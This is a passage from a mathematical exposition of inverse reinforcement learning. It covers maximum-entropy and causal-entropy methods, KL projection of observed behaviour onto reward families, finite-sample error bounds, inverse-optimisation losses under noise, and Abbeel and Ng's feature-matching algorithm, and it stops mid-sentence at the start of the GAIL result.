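$$D(P_E, P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_E(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

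The weights don't affect the first term. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average log-probability of the demonstrator's choices under the model, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. *Information Theory and Statistics* gives the same result for any family of distributions.

The next step rewrites the softmax formula as $\lambda \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)$. Each $Q_\theta$ contains the expected value of the next state, so over a whole trajectory the values of all states after the first cancel on average. Let $\phi_E$ be the total of each feature that the demonstrator collects on average, $H(\pi_E)$ the average total entropy of its choices, and $J(\theta)$ the most that any policy can achieve in reward plus entropy bonus. Then

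$$\lambda\, D(P_E, P_\theta) = J(\theta) - \theta \cdot \phi_E - \lambda H(\pi_E).$$

The right side is the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the best policy under $\theta$, so projection finds the reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is closest to optimal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves this identity for both finite and infinite sets of states and actions.

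$J(\theta)$ is itself the result of a maximisation, so the whole problem has a min-max form:

$$\min_\theta \max_\pi \;\; \theta \cdot (\phi_\pi - \phi_E) + \lambda H(\pi).$$

For any one policy, this expression is linear in $\theta$. The maximum of linear functions is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. The gradient at $\theta$ is $\phi_\theta - \phi_E$, the model agent's feature totals minus the demonstrator's. Unless a limit on the weights prevents it, these totals are equal at the minimum.

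An algorithm follows directly:

1. Start with some weights and compute the soft-optimal policy.
2. Compute the features that this policy collects on average.
3. Raise the weight of each feature the policy collects too little of, lower the weight of each one it collects too much of, and repeat.

If the model driver uses toll roads less often than the real drivers do, for example, the algorithm reduces the penalty on tolls.

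Solving the planning problem again after every change in the weights is slow. Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, instead alternate single updates to the policy and the weights, estimating both from simulated trajectories. They use the min-max form because the demonstrator may not be optimal for any reward in the family. They prove that, with more updates and longer demonstrations, the demonstrator's expected shortfall under the returned reward approaches the smallest that any reward in the family allows. They call this smallest shortfall the realizability error, and it equals the misfit multiplied by the temperature, with later steps discounted.

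Many current methods use a neural network as the reward instead of a weighted sum. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that maximum likelihood still makes sense in this case and seems to work well in practice, but that the argument from matching features no longer applies. The objective may also be non-convex in the network's parameters.

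### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Historically, the derivation ran in the opposite direction. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) started from Abbeel and Ng's idea of finding a policy with the same feature totals as the demonstrator. Such a policy earns as much as the demonstrator under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features. But many policies can have the same totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for choosing among them. In the three-option example, shares of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 give an average of 0.9, but so do shares of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.

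Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy because any other would imply preferences that the feature totals don't support. This distribution is the projected behaviour. To see why, let $\pi_\theta$ be the soft-optimal policy that matches the demonstrator's feature totals, and let $\pi$ be any other policy that matches them. Since $\pi_\theta$ maximises the sum of reward and entropy bonus, $\pi$ can't have a higher sum. Their feature totals are equal, so their rewards are too, and $\pi$ can't have higher entropy. In this version, the weights are Lagrange multipliers, which measure how strongly each matching requirement constrains the solution.

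They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. After fitting the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
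|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational (better of two variants) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning finds weights under which the observed routes score better than the alternatives by a clear margin. The maximum entropy model did best, but only by one or two percentage points over the Boltzmann-rational model. Most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route came from learning weights, whichever method was used.

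Ziebart and colleagues illustrate how the two models differ using three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann-rational driver first chooses between two equally good roads, so the driver takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

Road networks are nearly deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. For random environments, the 2008 paper offered an approximation in which the probability of an action depends on the average of the exponential of the reward that follows. This makes the model agent seek risk. Suppose the agent must choose between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble with an even chance of 3 or −3. A soft-optimal agent has no preference, so it takes the gamble half the time. Under the approximation, the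 gamble has a weight of $(e^3 + e^{-3})/2$, or about 10, and the safe option has a weight of 1, so the agent takes the gamble 91 per cent of the time. An analyst who used this model would conclude that a person who takes half of such gambles is avoiding risk.

Gleave and Toyer trace the problem to maximising the entropy of the whole trajectory, which includes the randomness of the environment and so favours actions with uncertain results. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey corrected this in their 2010 paper, *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, by counting only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when it acts. This causal entropy is the $H(\pi)$ in the min-max problem above. In deterministic environments the two versions agree.

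### Fitting the weights to a finite record

The derivation uses the demonstrator's true averages, but the analyst has only a sample of $n$ trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour examined replacing the true averages with sample averages. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood and the min-max problem have the same solutions. With a finite sample, they still have the same solutions if the environment, including its starting state, is deterministic, but not in general if it is random.

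The difference comes from luck. Suppose a person has 20 chances to take a gamble that pays off half the time, accepts 10 of them and wins 8. The only feature is winning. The min-max method fits a model agent that also wins 8 times on average. Such an agent has to accept 16 of the 20 gambles, so the method gives winning a high weight. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices, and because the person accepted half the gambles, the best weight is zero. With more data, the share of accepted gambles that pay off approaches a half, and the two methods converge.

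In the derivation, the values of later states cancelled only on average. In a sample, each transition leaves a residual equal to the value of the state the agent reached minus the expected value of the next state. These residuals average zero in the long run but rarely sum to exactly zero in any one record.

This seems to favour maximum likelihood, but the residuals can also make the negative log-likelihood it minimises non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this with an example that has two states, $x$ and $y$, and two steps. The agent starts in $x$. Action $a$ takes it to $y$, and action $b$ takes it to either state with equal probability. At the second step, taking action $a$ earns $\theta_x$ in $x$ and $\theta_y$ in $y$. In the only recorded trajectory, the agent chose $b$, landed in $y$ and chose $a$. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at weights $(2, 4)$ and 1.48 at $(-4,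 2)$, but 1.64 at the midpoint $(-1, 3)$. A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so this one is not convex, and a downhill search is not guaranteed in general to find the best weights.

The analyst therefore has a convex method that picks up noise from the environment and a less noisy one that may be hard to compute. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say it is an open question whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical in random environments, even with small tables of states and actions.

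The two methods agree on any sample if the analyst starts with a class of policies and uses their log-policy rewards as the reward family, because every state then has a soft value of zero and there are no residuals. Both methods then amount to copying the behaviour directly within that class. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, take a related approach. They first fit a policy from a broad class by penalised maximum likelihood, without reference to a reward family, and then construct a reward that would produce it.

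**How fast the error falls.** For the min-max method with linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the error from a finite sample. Let $P_*$ be the projected behaviour that unlimited data would give, and $\hat P$ the behaviour fitted to $n$ trajectories. Once $n$ is large enough, with high probability

$$D(P_E, \hat P) \le D(P_E, P_*) + \frac{C}{n},$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the environment, the features, the temperature and the required confidence. Earlier bounds for methods of this kind fell only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A hundred times as much data divides the new bound on the excess error by a hundred, where the older ones would have fallen by a factor of ten. The squared error in the weights also falls as $1/n$. They prove that in a deterministic environment, when the family does contain the demonstrator's reward, no method can improve on this rate for the weights.

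The bound holds even if no reward in the family produces the demonstrator's behaviour. In that case, the fitted behaviour converges to the projected behaviour, and the misfit $D(P_E, P_*)$ remains however much data the analyst collects. Under standard large-sample theory, the average excess in the three-option example is about $0.68/n$, which is 0.007 nats after 100 choices and 0.0007 after 1,000. The misfit stays at 0.148 nats, so after 100 choices almost all of the error comes from the choice of family.

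The theorem assumes that the weights are bounded and that every change in them changes behaviour, although the proof extends to cases where some changes don't. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how well this theoretical result carries over to practical problems.

### Existence, uniqueness and a right angle

**A closest policy may not exist.** Suppose the agent in the three-option example always chooses the option with feature value 2. The divergence at weight $\theta$ is then $\log(1 + e^{-\theta} + e^{-2\theta})$, which is 0.007 at $\theta = 5$ and 0.00005 at $\theta = 10$. It approaches zero as the weight grows but never reaches it, so no finite weight is best. *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* (2009) analyses such cases using "directions of recession", along which the likelihood never falls.

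The projection does not exist when the observed feature average is at an extreme of what is possible. A deterministic agent's average need not be at an extreme. An agent that always chooses the middle option has an average of 1, the same as an agent that chooses uniformly at random, so the first agent's projection exists and is the uniform choice. But if the analyst allows every reward on states and actions, the features are the occupancies, and every deterministic agent is at an extreme because it never takes some of the actions open to it.

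One remedy is to add the limiting behaviours to the set. *Information Theory and Statistics* proves that the closest distribution then always exists and is unique for exponential families, the class that includes the three-option model. *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families* (2009) makes the same point in terms of parameters, showing that the weights diverge to infinity while the feature averages converge to the observed ones.

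The other remedy is to limit the size of the weights, as Renard et al. and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do. A closest policy then always exists, but its feature averages may no longer match those of the observed behaviour. With weights between −1 and 1, the agent that always chooses the last option projects to a weight of 1, which produces a policy that chooses that option only two thirds of the time.

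**The projected behaviour is unique, even if the reward isn't.** In the two-room world, many rewards on rooms are equally good because only the difference between the rooms matters, but they all produce the same behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the divergence curves upwards in every direction of the weights except those that leave behaviour unchanged, so two different behaviours can't both be closest to the observed one.

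Projecting a second time changes nothing, because the projected behaviour already belongs to the behaviour set and its divergence from itself is zero. An analyst who received only the projected policy would find a perfect fit and could not detect the original misfit. Records with the same feature averages also project to the same behaviour. For example, an agent with shares of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 and another with shares of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 have opposite attitudes to the middle option, yet both project to a weight of −0.15. Only the misfit distinguishes them, with 0.148 nats for the first and 0.766 for the second.

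**The divergences add up like squared distances.** If the feature averages of the demonstrator and the projected behaviour agree, then for any weights $\theta$

$$D(P_E, P_\theta) = D(P_E, P_*) + D(P_*, P_\theta).$$

This is the Pythagorean identity, with KL divergence in place of squared distance and a right angle at the projected behaviour. In *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background*, Csiszár describes the two sides of the angle as the set of all distributions with given feature averages and the exponential family built from the same features.

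For decisions over time, the identity follows from the earlier formula for the demonstrator's shortfall. If $\theta_*$ are the weights of the projected behaviour, subtracting the formula at $\theta_*$ from the formula at $\theta$ gives

$$D(P_E, P_\theta) - D(P_E, P_*) = \frac{J(\theta) - J(\theta_*) - (\theta - \theta_*) \cdot \phi_E}{\lambda}.$$

The right side depends on the demonstrator only through its feature totals. The projected behaviour has the same totals, so substituting it for the demonstrator leaves the right side unchanged. The left side becomes $D(P_*, P_\theta) - 0$, which proves the identity. The argument also works in random environments. If a limit on the weights stops the averages from agreeing, the left side of the identity is at least as large as the right.

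In the three-option example, a model agent with a weight of zero chooses uniformly at random. The divergence between the observed and uniform shares is 0.1553 nats, which is the sum of the misfit, 0.1478, and the divergence between the projected and uniform shares, 0.0075. Using the best weight instead of zero therefore reduces the divergence from the observed shares by only about 5 per cent.

Because the misfit doesn't depend on $\theta$, ranking all possible weights by how well they fit the observed behaviour gives the same order as ranking them by how well they fit the projected behaviour. An analyst who has the projected behaviour therefore doesn't need the original record to choose among rewards in the family.

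### Swapping the order of the divergence

The KL divergence isn't symmetric, and an analyst could instead minimise $D(P_\theta, P_E)$, which machine-learning researchers call the reverse divergence. They call $D(P_E, P_\theta)$ the forward divergence. Statisticians use nearly opposite names. Csiszár's *I-Divergence Geometry of Distributions* (1975) defines an "I-projection" as minimising over the first distribution, so maximum likelihood is a "reverse I-projection". *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the same projection an M-projection.

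The two divergences can give very different answers. Suppose drivers approaching an obstacle can pass it on the left, drive straight at it or pass it on the right, with feature values of 0, 1 and 2. The shares of drivers choosing these options are 0.4995, 0.001 and 0.4995. The average feature value is 1, so the forward divergence gives a weight of zero. The projected driver therefore chooses uniformly at random and hits the obstacle a third of the time.

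The reverse divergence is large when the model often does what the demonstrators almost never do. It is 1.67 nats at a weight of zero and falls to about 0.69 nats at two equal minima, near weights of 6.2 and −6.2. The model driver almost always passes on the right near 6.2 and on the left near −6.2.

For imitation, this can be an advantage. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) reports experiments in which minimising the reverse divergence produced one of the demonstrated behaviours, while minimising the forward divergence produced an unsafe mixture of them. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) uses the reverse divergence for the same reason.

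The reverse divergence is less suitable for inferring a reward. It has two solutions, one in which drivers strongly prefer the right and one in which they strongly prefer the left, and the data favour neither. The forward solution would produce terrible driving, but its weight of zero correctly represents the drivers' lack of an overall preference for either side. The forward solution is also unique, because the set of shares with a given average meets the curve of soft-optimal behaviours only once. Csiszár's guarantee of uniqueness for the reverse divergence does not apply here, because it requires a convex set and this curve is not convex.

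The reverse divergence has a further practical problem. If the demonstrators never drove straight on, the divergence would be infinite for every soft-optimal model, because soft-optimal agents give every action nonzero probability.

### Projecting the agent in the two rooms

Under any reward that depends only on the room, the agent has the same probability $q$ of being in room 1 next, whichever room it is in now. No such reward can therefore produce the two-room agent's staying probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. To find the best $q$, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each room.

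In a long record, each room counts in proportion to the time the agent spends there. The agent leaves room 1 on a fifth of its steps there and room 2 on three tenths, so the flows balance when it spends 0.6 of its time in room 1 and 0.4 in room 2. The average log-likelihood per step is

$$0.6\,\big[0.8 \log q + 0.2 \log(1-q)\big] + 0.4\,\big[0.3 \log q + 0.7 \log(1-q)\big] = 0.6 \log q + 0.4 \log(1-q),$$

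which is highest at $q = 0.6$. The projected agent stays with probability 0.60 in room 1 and 0.40 in room 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for room 1 must exceed that for room 2 by $\log(0.6/0.4)/0.9$, or about 0.45. The misfit is 0.092 nats per step in room 1 and 0.184 in room 2, which averages 0.128.

Discounting complicates the link between likelihood and feature matching. Gleave and Toyer show that the two agree if later choices are given less weight, in line with the discount factor. This weighting makes no difference here as long as the agent starts in each room as often as it occupies that room in the long run, because the shares then stay at 0.6 and 0.4. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which deals with large populations of interacting agents, drops discounting and matches long-run averages directly.

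The weighting affects the answer because no reward on rooms produces the observed policy exactly. If one did, both weightings would lead to that policy. If the analyst had watched the agent equally often in each room, the best $q$ would be 0.55 and the reward difference would be about 0.22, half as large.

The fit also depends on the reward family. The one-weight family that rewards only staying in room 1 comes closer to the observed behaviour than the family of rewards on rooms. With the original weighting and start, its best weight is about 0.59, which gives staying probabilities of 0.72 and 0.41 and a misfit of 0.077 nats per step.

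The real agent and the agent projected onto rewards on rooms both spend 60 per cent of their time in room 1, so they earn the same average reward under every reward on rooms. But the real agent switches rooms on 24 per cent of its steps and the projected agent on 48 per cent. Suppose the true reward is the earlier one that reproduced the real agent's behaviour exactly, with a bonus for room 1 and a penalty for switching. The projected agent then earns about 0.27 less per step, because matching the features guarantees equal performance only for rewards in the family, and the true reward is outside it.

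## Matching behaviour when the demonstrator is assumed exactly optimal

Inverse optimisation, a branch of operations research that infers objectives from decisions, usually assumes that the decision-maker is exactly optimal, as did the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. Projecting observed behaviour onto the behaviour set is harder under this assumption than under soft optimality.

### Corners and edges

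Each reward makes one face of the polytope of occupancy measures optimal, so the behaviour set is a union of faces. In the two-room world, if the analyst allows every reward except those that make all policies equally good, the behaviour set is the outline of the quadrilateral. It isn't convex, because a point halfway between two edges lies inside the quadrilateral.

The occupancies of the agent that stays with probability 0.8 in room 1 and 0.7 in room 2 also lie inside the outline. If this agent starts in each room half the time, the nearest point on the outline belongs to an agent that always stays in room 1 and stays with probability 0.97 in room 2. A reward makes that behaviour optimal only if it makes the two actions in room 2 equally good.

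An agent near the middle of the figure is about equally far from several edges, so a few more observations can change which edge is nearest. The projected behaviour then jumps to another part of the outline, and the inferred reward changes too. Under soft optimality and the KL divergence, the projected behaviour instead moves smoothly as the observed feature averages change.

Analysts also have to exclude the zero reward, which fits every record. They commonly do this by fixing the size of the weights, for instance by requiring their squares to add up to one.

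Excluding the zero reward doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018) describes a population that wants to keep two costs low. The possible combinations of costs form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2). People weigh the costs differently, so half choose points near the second corner and half near the third. The average choice, (0.375, 0.375), is inside the triangle, so only zero weights make it optimal. If the analyst excludes zero weights, the fitted point must be on the boundary, and the nearest such point is (0.5, 0.5), on the side opposite (0, 0). The only non-zero weights that make this point optimal imply that people want both costs to be high.

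### Three measures of misfit

Let $\mu_E$ be the demonstrator's occupancy measure, $\mathcal{M}$ the polytope of possible occupancy measures, and $V_\theta(\mu)$ the value of $\mu$ under the reward with weights $\theta$. Let $\mathcal{O}(\theta)$ be the face of $\mathcal{M}$ where $V_\theta$ is highest. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) compares three losses, which in this notation are as follows.

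**Distance to the nearest optimal behaviour:**

$$\ell_{\text{dist}}(\theta) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{O}(\theta)} \lVert \mu_E - \nu \rVert^2.$$

**The suboptimality gap**, or how much more an optimal agent would earn than the demonstrator does:

$$\ell_{\text{gap}}(\theta) = \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} V_\theta(\nu) - V_\theta(\mu_E).$$

**Violation of the optimality conditions.** At an optimum, no small step in any permitted direction raises the value. This loss measures how badly the demonstrator's behaviour fails that test:

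$$\ell_{\text{cond}}(\theta) = \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} \nabla V_\theta(\mu_E) \cdot (\nu - \mu_E).$$

A related method uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. It chooses the weights that minimise the errors in these equations.

All three losses are zero when the demonstrator is optimal under $\theta$ and positive otherwise. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues consider the distance the best loss for predicting decisions, but it is hard to minimise because it jumps whenever a change in the weights moves the optimal behaviour to another corner. The gap is easier to minimise because it is convex in the weights when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

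They also prove that, for a concave objective,

$$\ell_{\text{cond}}(\theta) \ge \ell_{\text{gap}}(\theta) \ge \frac{c}{2}\, \ell_{\text{dist}}(\theta),$$

where $c$ measures how sharply the objective curves. If it curves sharply, a small gap implies that the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal behaviour. But the value of a policy is linear in its occupancies, so in a Markov decision process $c$ is zero and a small gap implies nothing about distance. For example, an agent that always takes the slightly worse of two options has a tiny gap, although it never does what an optimal agent would do. Linearity also makes $\ell_{\text{cond}}$ equal to $\ell_{\text{gap}}$, which leaves two different losses to choose between.

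### An example where the losses disagree

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly among three options with feature values of 0, 3 and 4. It chooses them in shares of 0.38, 0.45 and 0.17, so the average feature value is 2.03. To rule out the zero reward, the analyst requires the feature's reward weight to be either +1 or −1.

| Weight | Optimal shares | Squared distance from observed shares | Suboptimality gap |
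|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.04 | 4 − 2.03 = 1.97 |
| −1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.62 | 2.03 − 0 = 2.03 |

The distance selects −1, because the agent chooses the option with value 0 more often than the option with value 4. The gap selects +1, because the average of 2.03 is slightly closer to 4 than to 0. The two losses therefore lead to opposite conclusions about what the agent wants.

The two losses disagree because the gap measures a mistake by how much reward the agent gives up. If the agent wants high values, choosing 3 instead of 4 gives up only 1. The distance uses feature values only to determine which option is optimal, so it treats choosing 3 and choosing 0 as equal errors. The gap is more appropriate when the agent is less likely to make mistakes that give up more reward, and the distance is more appropriate for errors in recording the choices that are unrelated to the reward.

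The gap is also a limiting case of the KL projection, which minimises the demonstrator's combined shortfall in reward and entropy bonus. As the temperature falls to zero, only the shortfall in reward remains. In this example, the KL projection selects −1 at temperatures above about 0.49 and +1 below that.

Neither loss gives a stable answer for every record. If the record contains 100 choices, moving one from the option with value 4 to the option with value 0 lowers the average to 1.99, and the gap then selects −1 too. An analyst would need more than 10,000 choices to distinguish an average of 2.03 from 2 with 95 per cent confidence. The distance switches when the options with values 0 and 4 are equally common, and this record is further from that point than from the point where the gap switches.

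The losses can also all be lower for the wrong weights than for the right ones. In Dong and Zeng's triangle, the gap is 0.75 for equal weights on keeping both costs low and 0.25 for equal weights on making both high.

### Noisy records and consistency

A method is consistent if its estimate approaches the true parameters as the amount of data grows. In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) study whether inverse optimisation methods are consistent when the analyst records each decision with error. Their agent receives a signal, such as the outdoor temperature, and solves a convex problem whose parameters the analyst does not know. They prove that minimising the average squared distance between recorded and predicted decisions is consistent if the model is correct, the errors average zero and are independent of the decisions, and different parameters lead to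 different decisions.

If the model is wrong, there are no true parameters to find, but the prediction error can still approach the lowest value possible under that model. Aswani and colleagues prove this convergence when the agent's objective is strictly curved, so that each signal has exactly one best response. Without strict curvature, they prove it only for a relaxed method that treats nearly optimal decisions as optimal. A Markov decision process falls into this second case because a policy's value is linear in its occupancies.

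They also prove that minimising the distance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Their proof uses an agent whose own problem is trivial. The signal picks out a cell $(i, j, k)$ in a three-dimensional table, and the agent chooses the number $a_i b_j c_k$. Inferring the parameters then requires finding three lists of numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose products best match a given table, which is a known NP-hard problem.

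Earlier methods based on violations of the optimality conditions are faster, but Aswani and colleagues show with a counterexample that they are inconsistent. An agent sees a signal $u$ and picks a number $x$ between 0 and 10 to minimise $x^2 - (\theta + u)x$. Its best choice is half of $\theta + u$, capped at 10. The true $\theta$ is 10 and the signal is equally likely to be 0 or 20, so the agent picks 5 or 10. Each choice is recorded with an error of +1 or −1, so the analyst sees 4 or 6 when the signal is 0, and 9 or 11 when it is 20.

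Minimising the distance gives the correct estimate, $\theta = 10$. When the signal is 20, the predicted choice is 10 whatever $\theta$ is, so those records don't affect the estimate. When the signal is 0, the best prediction is 5, which requires $\theta$ to be 10. With unlimited data, the method based on $\ell_{\text{cond}}$ instead converges to 9.84, and the method based on KKT errors converges to 6.59.

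The record of 9 lowers the estimate of $\theta$ in both methods. The upper limit stopped the agent at 10, but in the record the agent appears to have stopped at 9 by choice. That choice looks like less of a mistake when $\theta$ is low, since the squared violation is $(2+\theta)^2$. More generally, Aswani and colleagues attribute the bias to measuring errors in the objective and the constraints when the noise affects the decisions.

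The plain suboptimality gap avoids the bias in this example. When the signal is 20, the gaps for the records of 9 and 11 are $1+\theta$ and $1-\theta$, so $\theta$ cancels from their average. Recording errors with a mean of zero cancel in the same way whenever the objective is linear in the recorded quantities. But the demonstrator's own mistakes don't cancel, because optimal behaviour is on the boundary of the feasible set and every mistake moves it inwards.

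Aswani and colleagues propose searching a grid of parameter values, which is feasible for up to about five parameters. For larger problems, they average the responses to similar signals to remove noise, then fit the parameters to the averages. They tested the second method on simulated responses that followed a square-root rule outside the fitted family. The table shows the prediction error beyond the noise.

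| Method | 10 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, then fitting | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Optimality conditions ($\ell_{\text{cond}}$) | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| KKT errors | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The consistent method was the worst of the three with 10 records and by far the best with 1,000. On real data from a thermostat in a university building in Berkeley, the grid search had a mean squared prediction error of 1.31 after 1,000 records, compared with about 2.2 for each of the other methods.

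Consistency is a property of large samples, and other methods can do better with small ones. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues minimise the gap for the worst distribution of data within a certain radius of the observed one, which protects against overfitting. In their experiments, this often predicted new decisions better than the consistent method of minimising the distance.

### Noise in inverse optimal control

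Control engineers face the same problem when they infer a machine's or a person's objective from measured movements. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) examines how noise affects the KKT method when the demonstrator is subject to limits. Suppose a driver would like to go faster but keeps exactly to a limit of 100 km/h. Under the KKT conditions, a limit can affect behaviour only when the driver is exactly at it. A noisy speedometer almost never reads exactly 100, so the method treats the limit as irrelevant and infers that the driver likes driving at about 100.

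Rickenbach and colleagues replace each limit with a penalty for exceeding it, and smooth the penalty so that it also has some effect just below the limit. They prove that the exact version of the penalty gives the same estimate as the original method when the demonstrations are optimal and noise-free. In noisy simulations of three systems, the smoothed version was more accurate than the usual ways of relaxing the KKT conditions. The method still fits by least squares, which they acknowledge is generally biased when the measurements contain errors, although it works well if the errors are small.

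*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems under noisy observations* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that is both convex and consistent. It describes behaviour by its occupancy measure, which makes the demonstrator's problem linear. Noise can still bias the features. If a feature is the squared distance from the centre of a lane, measurement noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ to its average, even if the noise has mean zero. Wang and colleagues therefore use the known noise distribution and dynamics to estimate what the averages would have been without noise. They then look for weights that satisfy the optimality conditions for these corrected averages.

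This does not contradict the NP-hardness result, because their problem has more structure. The cost is a weighted sum of known features, the noise distribution is known, and the demonstrator is exactly optimal for some cost in the family. They also assume that at least one action in some state is suboptimal under the true cost, which rules out a cost of zero. The method corrects errors in the record, but this kind of consistency is meaningless if no cost in the family makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal.

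### Matching feature averages by mixing policies

If the analyst only wants a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator, there is a way around the search for the nearest corner or edge. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm allows the learner to mix several optimal policies. Let $\phi_E$ be the demonstrator's discounted feature totals and $\bar\phi$ the learner's current ones. The simpler version of the algorithm, the projection method, works as follows:

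1. Start with any policy and set $\bar\phi$ to its feature totals.
2. Set the weights to $w = \phi_E - \bar\phi$, which rewards the features the learner collects too little of and penalises those it collects too much of.
3. Find an optimal policy for these weights and compute its feature totals.
4. Draw a line through $\bar\phi$ and the new totals, and move $\bar\phi$ to the point on it nearest to $\phi_E$.
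5. Stop if $\bar\phi$ is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\phi_E$. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Step 3 always finds a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator under the current weights, so moving towards that policy's totals brings $\bar\phi$ closer to $\phi_E$. For $k$ features scaled between 0 and 1 and a fixed tolerance and discount factor, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to $k \log k$. At the end, the learner finds the mixture of policies whose totals are closest to $\phi_E$. At the start of each run, it draws a policy at random from this mixture and follows it throughout.

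In the example with feature values of 0, 3 and 4, suppose the algorithm starts with the policy that always chooses 0. The demonstrator's average is 2.03, so the weight is positive and the optimal policy is to choose 4. Mixing the two policies so that the learner chooses 4 with probability 0.5075 matches this average, and the algorithm stops. The learner never chooses 3, although it is the demonstrator's most common choice.

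Each policy in this mixture is optimal for some non-zero weight, but the weights have opposite signs. The mixture is optimal only at a weight of zero. A mixed policy therefore needn't be optimal for any reward in the family except trivial ones, and the analyst can't infer a preference from it.

The weights at each step only give the direction from the learner's current behaviour to the demonstrator's, and they shrink to zero as the two converge. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the algorithm's "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from the policies found so far.

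### What matching guarantees

If the learner's feature totals $\phi_\pi$ are within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, then for any weights $w$ of length at most one,

$$|w \cdot \phi_\pi - w \cdot \phi_E| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \phi_\pi - \phi_E \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The learner therefore earns nearly the same return as the demonstrator under every such reward, so the analyst doesn't need to know which one is true. The demonstrator doesn't need to be optimal either.

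Abbeel and Ng show that, for a fixed tolerance, discount factor and confidence level, a number of demonstrations proportional to $k \log k$ suffices to estimate $\phi_E$ accurately enough. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, so fewer may be enough in practice.

Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that this guarantee also means the learner will do almost as badly as the demonstrator. For cases where the analyst knows which features are good, they suggest choosing the policy whose advantage over the demonstrator is largest under the least favourable non-negative weights. In the three-option example, if higher values are known to be better, the learner always chooses 4 and gains 1.97 over the demonstrator. This improvement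 comes from prior knowledge about the feature, not from the demonstrations.

Matching by itself guarantees nothing about rewards outside the class. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the middle option and 0 for the others. The demonstrator earns 0.45 on average and the mixed learner earns nothing, although their feature averages agree exactly. Abbeel and Ng prove that if the true reward is close to one in the class, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest difference between the two rewards. Here, no multiple of the feature comes within 0.57 of the true reward on every option, so the bound allows an extra loss of 1.14, which is more than the agent could ever earn.

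The guarantee also requires that the learner be able to match the demonstrator. A robot that lacks a person's sense of touch, for example, may have no available policy with the same feature totals. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for a finite set of available policies. Its method guarantees that the learner's shortfall is at most $3/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance from the demonstrator's distribution of states and actions to that of the closest available policy, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The bound holds for any reward between 0 and 1, but it is only useful if the closest policy's distribution is near the demonstrator's.

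### How the penalty on rewards determines the distance

Matching feature totals is one case of a more general result. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, consider an analyst who infers a reward and then trains a soft-optimal agent on it. The analyst may use any reward $r$ but pays a penalty $\psi(r)$, a convex function that discourages some rewards or forbids them. They prove that the resulting policy is the solution of

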